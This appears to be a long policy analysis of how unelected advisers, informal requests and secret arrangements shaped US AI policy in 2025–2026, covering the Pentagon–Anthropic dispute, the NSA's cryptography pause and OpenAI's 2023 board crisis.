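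The count shows that Sacks had a wide financial interest in the success of AI companies, but not that he gave any advice in order to make money. That would be hard to prove either way, because an investor who believes in light regulation would probably recommend it whether or not he owned the shares. The count is also a poor guide to how much he stood to gain, since many software firms now describe themselves as AI businesses and some of the stakes may be tiny. The waivers don't settle the matter in his favour, because the White House decided that his interests were acceptable and nobody outside it had to agree.

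Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that his time as a special government employee had ended. If he had worked every weekday from Trump's inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit by late July 2025. But according to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, the limit counts days worked, and he did not work them consecutively. The count depends on records that the adviser and the White House keep.

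Sacks then moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of experts from industry and universities, as co-chair with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which develops AI models. Sacks told Bloomberg Television that the new role would let him make recommendations on a broader range of technology and that he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. By June he had stepped back from day-to-day work, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on his and Krishnan's work inside the White House, Axios reported. Krishnan left at the end of that month, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

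The day limit worked as Congress intended and ended Sacks's job, but it had less effect on whether the president could hear from him. When the White House answered questions about AI safety in November 2026, it pointed to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from the science council, according to ABC News. If the White House publishes a committee report, it is at least more visible than advice given in conversation, because people can read it and see who signed it.

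### Elon Musk and the court filing

Musk became a special government employee in January 2025 while running xAI. The public knew him as the leader of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that Trump set up on his first day back in office to cut spending and staff. In February a group of states sued, arguing that Musk was using the powers of a senior officer without the Senate's consent.

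The government answered with a sworn statement from Joshua Fisher, director of the White House's Office of Administration. Fisher described Musk as a senior adviser to the president with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". Fisher said Musk could advise Trump and pass on the president's instructions, but was neither the head nor an employee of DOGE.

Musk spoke publicly as if he could make decisions as well as give advice. In early February, DOGE staff helped to shut down most of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and Musk wrote on X that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". Later that month, federal workers received an email asking what they had done in the past week, and Musk announced that he would treat a failure to reply as a resignation. On 4 March, Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE, two weeks after Fisher had sworn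 that Musk did not.

There were also signs that Musk's power was limited. Patel, the new FBI director, told his staff to hold off answering the email, and in early March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. Fisher's statement may also have been literally true. If an agency head signed each order, he had the formal authority, even if he signed because he believed that Musk spoke for the president. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Fisher denied that Musk had formal authority, while the states were complaining about Musk's real authority. But Fisher also denied that Musk had "actual" authority, and the courts had to look at who had decided what.

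On 18 February, Judge Tanya Chutkan, who heard the states' case in Washington, refused to issue an emergency order because the states had not shown they faced immediate and irreparable harm. She added that they had raised legitimate questions about the apparently unchecked authority of an unelected person.

A month later Judge Theodore Chuang, in Maryland, ruled for a group of USAID workers. After examining individual decisions, he found that Musk had probably violated the Appointments Clause. He found no evidence that an official with the authority to close USAID's headquarters and website had made those decisions, and concluded that Musk probably had. An appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later. Its judges thought the government was likely to win because the evidence fitted the account that Musk had acted as an adviser and that authorised officials had approved the cuts.

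On 27 May, Chutkan let the states' case against Musk and DOGE go ahead, rejecting the argument that Musk could not be an officer because he held no formal office. He left the government within days, as his own 130 days ran out.

These were all early rulings about what the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove, or were entitled to try to prove. The judges disagreed mainly about how much an official's signature matters. If an authorised official's approval is enough, an adviser can direct almost anything as long as such an official signs, and he gets into legal trouble only when he acts before getting the signature. Courts that look beyond the signature have to work out whether the official made a real choice, which is hard to do from emails and posts on X.

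### Laura Loomer and the dismissals of April 2025

Loomer is a far-right activist who often appeared with Trump during his 2024 campaign. She held no office and was not a special government employee. On 2 April 2025 she met Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to remove National Security Council staff whom she considered disloyal, according to several people who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025, *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns*). The vice-president and Wiles were also there, as were the head of the White House personnel office and Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, whose staff she was criticising.

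The personnel office dismissed at least three senior officials and several junior ones after the meeting. The senior officials included Feith, who worked on technology and national security; Brian Walsh, who worked on intelligence; and Thomas Boodry, who dealt with Congress.

Trump confirmed on Thursday that he had fired "some" officials, but played down Loomer's part. He said she had "recommended certain people for jobs" and that he sometimes took such recommendations, as he did from others, adding "I listen to everybody". Loomer came close to claiming credit, referring on X to the officials she had "reported" to Trump and saying she had presented him with research findings.

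Several people with knowledge of the meeting described what Loomer asked for, the dismissals followed within about a day, and Trump acknowledged that they had talked about personnel. It is reasonable to think that she affected the timing of the dismissals and perhaps the choice of whom to dismiss. It is less certain that those officials would have kept their jobs without her. Waltz was already in trouble for accidentally adding a journalist to a group chat about military strikes in Yemen, and he had sent about 160 staff back to their home agencies in the administration's first days. Loomer had complained before the meeting that Waltz had left her out of the vetting of his staff, so she had not influenced the original appointments.

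The evidence that Loomer caused the firings at the NSA is much thinner. Senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees announced that Trump had fired the agency's head, General Haugh. His civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, also lost her post. *National Security Agency chief fired as Trump ousts another top military officer*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, said the reason was unclear, and the NSA declined to comment. Loomer wrote, without giving evidence, that both had been disloyal, and objected that Haugh had been picked by General Mark Milley, whom Trump regarded as an enemy. Her post shows that she wanted the dismissals and knew how to explain them to her followers, but not that she caused them. Trump had already dismissed several other senior officers, including the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and he said that any personnel decisions were his own.

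Haugh, whom the Senate had confirmed to run the agency, lost the job after just over a year without a public explanation. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, immediately demanded one. Congress could summon Haugh's superiors to explain his removal, but Loomer held no government post that she could be questioned about or removed from.

### The testing centre

The federal testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up in November 2023 under President Joe Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its influence depends on companies voluntarily giving it access and on others trusting its findings, so its leadership and freedom to publish matter more than they would for a regulator with legal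 powers.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct it. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. Burns left within days. The *Washington Post* reported that officials had asked him to resign, and that his removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

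The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still in the process of joining when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site corrected its story, which had first said that Burns would leave the centre.

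According to the *Post*, the White House removed Burns as director because of his former employer, while Commerce said it had changed its mind about a candidate who had not properly started. In both accounts, the government chose Burns and dropped him almost at once. Commerce gave no reason for the change, so its statement does not contradict the *Post*'s explanation. Who made the decision remains in dispute. This matters because the commerce secretary has to defend his department's appointments before Congress, whereas White House aides who tell him whom to drop usually do not.

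Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary". The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, praised the scientific leadership Fall would bring and did not say the appointment was temporary. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote to Lutnick that according to public reporting the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Neither Axios nor MeriTalk reported that Fall had been forced out, so this claim has less support than the one about Burns. In July Commerce expected to name a new director within weeks, but by early November it had not. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, was in charge in the meantime.

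The centre also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order from Trump. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

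The executive order gave joint responsibility for setting up a classified testing process to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects the country's essential systems. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questioned whether CISA could do the job, since the administration had cut a third of its staff and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

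Keeping some results secret can be justified, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computers could help criminals choose which model to use. Despite the pause, the centre and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained more specifically that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI plan had directed it to research the subject and publish where appropriate. Republicans valued the centre's public work too. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of the Republican senator Ted Budd, credited the centre with a leading role in showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

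In November, two former officials revealed that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which suggests that they, at least, expected somebody to enforce the arrangement. Their account omits many details, including which office it was and what the staff had to send there. They also did not say that anyone had changed a finding, so the critics' fear of softened findings is about what the arrangement would allow.

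The centre needs more prominence and money, which closeness to the president might bring. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funds and support. A department that ignores a small office inside Commerce might pay attention if it knew the president's staff read that office's reports. The centre's formal independence had given it little protection by then, since officials had already replaced its director and paused its reports.

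But an open arrangement could also bring the centre money and attention. If an executive order moved the centre into the White House, Congress and the companies would know who was responsible for its findings, and a new director could insist on the right to publish them. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department remains formally responsible for work that somebody else may be directing, and the centre could lose any attention it gains when the interested official leaves. Several such officials had left the White House by the autumn of 2026.

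### Susie Wiles and the gap she left

The Information described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" during her last eight months as chief of staff, but Axios had written in June that she was not typically involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts can be right if she settled disputes between departments and left the details to them. The eight months began around the time Sacks left, and he had been the only person in the administration whose title put him in charge of AI.

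Susie Wiles's part in the Anthropic dispute fits that reading. In April 2026 the company was fighting the government in court while officials worried about what its Mythos model could do to the banks. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took those worries to Wiles, who helped reopen communication with the company. On 17 April she and Bessent met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one person said that everyone had been complaining and that the matter "got elevated to Susie". Wiles could do this without any legal power over AI companies because she could bring the people in the dispute together, and they knew she could take the result to Trump.

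Departments needed someone in that position. By June, Bessent and Cairncross, the national cyber director, disagreed over the response to new AI models. According to Axios' unnamed sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Lutnick had imposed export controls on Anthropic and was discussing access to advanced models with other governments. All three held Senate-confirmed posts and had a plausible claim to authority over part of AI policy, but none could give orders to the others.

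Trump said in September that he would appoint a new AI czar. *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems* (Gold, 2026) called this an attempt to smooth over the industry's bad publicity. Days after the Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, Trump announced that Miller would replace Wiles on 9 November. He wrote that Wiles would move to the "Trump Political Operation" but did not explain what she would do there (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). If she still advises Trump on AI from there, she will do so without a government post.

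Miller's first known intervention in this area came quickly. Cairncross was out by 20 November, and Miller had reportedly pushed for his removal, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The objection had some basis, since Cairncross had no formal cybersecurity experience before his nomination. But the Senate had approved him, and if the reports are right, he lost his post at the urging of an official it had never voted on.

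Reports conflicted on who would be acting cyber director. Matishak wrote that it would be Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Four days later, Sabin (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that Jay Clayton had the acting job and that Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent one. Clayton was already director of national intelligence and Trump's AI czar, and he led the new Super Intelligence Force. A senior administration official said that the subjects overlapped and that Clayton would leave the cyber post once the Senate confirmed Davies.

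Miller inherited Wiles's title, but no document required departments to bring him their AI disputes. They had brought them to Wiles because of her standing with them and with Trump. Clayton may now settle such disputes, since he has more formal authority over AI than Wiles did. A former CISA official told Sabin that the changes could concentrate decisions on federal cybersecurity in the White House. Another predicted that with so few settled leaders, the administration would in some ways "cede the narrative back to the companies".

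## Intelligence and defence agencies and the AI companies, 2026

Clayton runs AI policy alongside his main job as director of national intelligence, overseeing the American intelligence agencies. He took that job in August 2026, and on 4 October Trump announced on social media that Clayton would also lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. No law gives American security agencies a general power to approve or stop AI models. In 2026 they instead influenced the AI companies through contracts, private orders and requests, and kept much of this secret.

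### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force takes its name from Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force coordinates the government's work on AI and consults AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of essential infrastructure. Its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members.

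A president cannot create new legal powers over companies by announcing a task force, so this one depends on the powers its members already had. For example, Ferguson's agency can pursue companies that deceive consumers, and Michael negotiates with AI companies for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (then Wiles, now Miller). Unless Trump has changed the arrangement, the vice-president and a cabinet secretary sit on a body that answers to an aide the Senate never voted on.

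Clayton did go through Senate confirmation, but for a narrower job. In July the Senate Intelligence Committee questioned him as the prospective head of the intelligence agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that by October he was to lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that in November he also took on the interim cyber post, with Davies assisting him as a senior adviser. Congress can still summon him, and on 18 November he told lawmakers that recent technology outages seemed to have unrelated technical causes. But the Senate has never voted on whether the intelligence chief should also run AI policy.

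A practical reason to give Clayton the job is that he oversees the NSA. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangerous abilities. VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" played a part in Trump's choice. The drawback is that an intelligence chief is used to working in secret, while AI policy affects people and companies that have nothing to do with intelligence.

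### Secret measures, a voluntary accord and an unpublished order

The White House had already begun private talks with the companies. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the two sides were working on secret safety measures. The companies were also suggesting ideas that would let them keep getting federal contracts, and lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The public does not know what measures came out of the talks.

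At the end of September, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement under which the industry would in effect police itself. If the accord is voluntary, the government cannot punish a company just for leaving it. A company that breaks a public promise may have to answer to the FTC for deceiving consumers. But if the promise was made confidentially to the White House, consumers cannot complain that it was broken, and only the officials who received it can hold the company to it.

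A letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June may illustrate the ad hoc strategy lawmakers complained of. The letter, signed by Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use the company's Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling all access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

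The letter had a legal basis in a 2018 export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the law lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one so broadly, and the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension to AI models unprecedented.

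The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, and argued that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. Because the Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, some people suspected the government was singling it out. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

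### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these facts as undisputed. The terms of use allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human making the decision.

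In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that the law on surveillance did not anticipate AI. A model can combine far more records than human analysts could read, so the government might learn a lot about people from information it had collected legally. On weapons, the company said Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could kill someone. Amodei wrote to Michael that Anthropic based its proposals on how its models behave and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move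 to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how AI is used, and in its view Anthropic was trying to control that use without holding office. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. This is a serious argument, because voters can replace the president who commands the armed forces but cannot replace Amodei. The word "lawful" would also have ruled out anything Congress had forbidden.

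But Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the word "veto" suggests. Lin found that it could not enforce the two prohibitions through software or directly see how the military used Claude. It had no way to cut off a use it disliked, and could only point to the contract and complain if it learned of a breach.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that otherwise the Pentagon would immediately declare the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

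At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic were trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, and told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

### Two courts, two answers

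Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explained. The two courts disagreed from the start.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Lin ruled for Anthropic at an early stage of the case |
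| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Three judges refused to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | The judges upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In April the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the prospect that a ruling for the company would have a court managing how the military obtained vital AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. At a hearing in May, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. They suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify his decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can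 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September they formed the majority, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Lin found the government's reasons weak. All of them were in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. In court the government retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

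Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without giving it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had broken the law on supply chain risks. She noted that officials had not behaved as though they feared sabotage, since the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and told it "we are very close here". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive settings. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president and his officials had violated the separation of powers.

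The two decisions concern different designations, so both can stand, but the judges clearly differed over how far to defer to the Pentagon. The Pentagon had a reasonable case for changing suppliers, since a military needs to know in wartime what its tools may do, and Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked. Its case for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic was much weaker, because the dispute over weapons and surveillance gives no reason to stop a company that makes parts for the army from using Claude to run its payroll.

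On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

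Anthropic therefore entered December with a partial victory. Lin had blocked the wider bans, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal. The designation that the Washington court upheld still restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and then written the case against it, had meanwhile joined the task force that coordinates AI policy for the whole government.

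### The NSA's request on cryptography

Part of the NSA's job is to break codes, and its work with the AI companies in 2026 concerned encryption. Encryption protects bank payments, messages and state secrets by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. If an AI model found a faster way to solve them, whoever had that method might be able to read what others had encrypted.

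VandeHei reported that, since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and the federal testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on this kind of mathematics. The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results.

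The most detailed account of the pause is a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two anonymous sources. They said all three companies had paused their AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked. One source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said Google had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

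On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI, whose discoveries had caused most of the concern, said in their joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards that the US government recommends. They also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

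The statement did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which would be an odd argument to endorse if the companies had voluntarily paused their own research. They may have been objecting politely to what the NSA wanted, or defending their decision to test models for these abilities. It is established that the companies found weaknesses, told the government and let it help decide what to publish. The claim that they stopped research at the NSA's request rests on anonymous sources, although several news organisations reported it. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond when Reuters asked about it, and OpenAI referred reporters to the statement.

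The NSA may want more than a pause. The two sources said it has shown the companies draft rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in codes, and the agency might see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

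The NSA may have a say on subjects other than cryptography. VandeHei reported that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name them or give the officials' grounds. One journalist's unsourced sentence is weak support for such a large claim. But the claim is consistent with Trump's June executive order, which gave the NSA partial responsibility for classified testing, and with what Commerce did to Fable and Mythos ten days later.

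### Why a request can work like an order

Suppose that a pause would cost an AI company 30 in lost research. If the company refuses to pause, there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will respond by delaying its next model or cancelling its contracts, which would cost it 500. Refusing would cost it 50 on average, so pausing is the better choice, even though no law requires it and officials would probably have done nothing. With these invented figures, refusing is better only if the chance of punishment is below 6 per cent.

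This can work without a threat, as long as the company knows what the government could do. Hoover, too, seldom needed to threaten anyone. By October 2026 every AI company had seen the Pentagon ban a supplier and Commerce force two models offline with a letter. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, Clayton oversees it, and its staff work with the officials who test models, so a company that disappoints the agency cannot be sure which of these people will hear about it.

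Asking several companies at once also makes it easier for each to agree. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. If they all stop, it might lose only 10 instead of 30, so a much smaller risk of punishment would persuade it. But unless the companies check with each other, each has to take the government's word that the others have stopped.

The NSA also has knowledge that the companies lack. A mathematician at Anthropic can tell that a code is weaker than people thought, but may not know which military systems depend on it or how close China is to the same discovery. Like the busy minister in Aghion and Tirole's model, the company may defer to the better-informed party because it cannot check the claims itself. Staff without security clearances cannot hear the full reasons for a request, which makes the imbalance worse.

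A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. Anthropic could sue over the supply chain designation because Hegseth had issued a formal decision and the government had to produce its reasons. When an official asks for something in a meeting, there may be no decision for a judge to review, and a company that has agreed has little ground for complaint.

None of this proves that the companies paused out of fear. They took their findings to the government themselves, and may well have thought a pause was sensible. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about "who sees what when" in such work. Anthropic had refused Hegseth in February, when the threat was explicit. A company can agree with a request and also worry about refusing it, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more while the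 reasons for the request are secret.

### Secrecy, speed and oversight

Officials had good reasons to keep the cryptography findings secret at first. Announcing exactly which codes are weak, and why, would help attackers before anyone could replace the codes. Even the companies that found the problem need time to do this, and they hope to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Congress would have needed months or years to pass a law, whereas the NSA could act as soon as the companies told it what their models could do. The NSA also issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. VandeHei, who revealed much of the secret arrangement, called it "smart, proactive thinking".

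Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot. He told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up most of the American lead in this field. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to see it.

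A different problem with the proposed first look is that an agency that breaks codes has a reason to delay the repair of a weakness it can use against other countries. The NSA did warn the public in December, which counts in its favour, but under a secret procedure nobody outside the government could tell how long it had held back a finding or why.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. In the Pentagon case, the claim about backdoor access helped justify a ban on Anthropic, and the government backed away from that claim only after the company sued and officials had to defend it before a judge. If Hegseth had made his demand in private and Anthropic had given in, the claim might never have been tested. In June, Just Security made a similar point about the Commerce letter, warning that one-off private directives leave both the industry and the public "in the dark" about the threat.

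Much of this disagreement concerns the findings, which may need to stay secret for a while. The government could still publish the rules for handling them, including who may ask a company to stop research, how long a pause may last and how the company can object, without revealing anything about any code. Congress's intelligence committees could examine the classified part in closed session. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed, but the export rules were public while companies and researchers fought them.

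## OpenAI in November 2023: a board overruled by funders and staff

The NSA may have got AI companies to pause research that it had no legal power to stop. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the dismissal last. It dismissed him on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving.

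### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, would benefit everyone. Computing power soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, though generously, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft's share of the profits reportedly stopped at $92 billion, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In a 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

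The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and chose its chief executive. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Earlier agreements had let Microsoft appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft and the other investors had only the kind of voting rights that typically protect an investor's money. Under the original 2019 deal, for example, any merger needed their approval, and Microsoft had an effective veto because it had supplied 85 per cent of the investors' money.

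Outsiders could not easily remove the directors either, because the directors elected their own successors. Ordinarily, only a court or the state officials who supervise charities could have intervened. By the definition used for Musk at SpaceX, OpenAI's directors also held nearly unaccountable positions.

The board had six members that November. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for OpenAI, and the other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders. The outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever gave it to them.

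### Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired, and immediately announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company hours later. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

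On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had "one idea". By that evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they would give up would cost about $25 billion, which is more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

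On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

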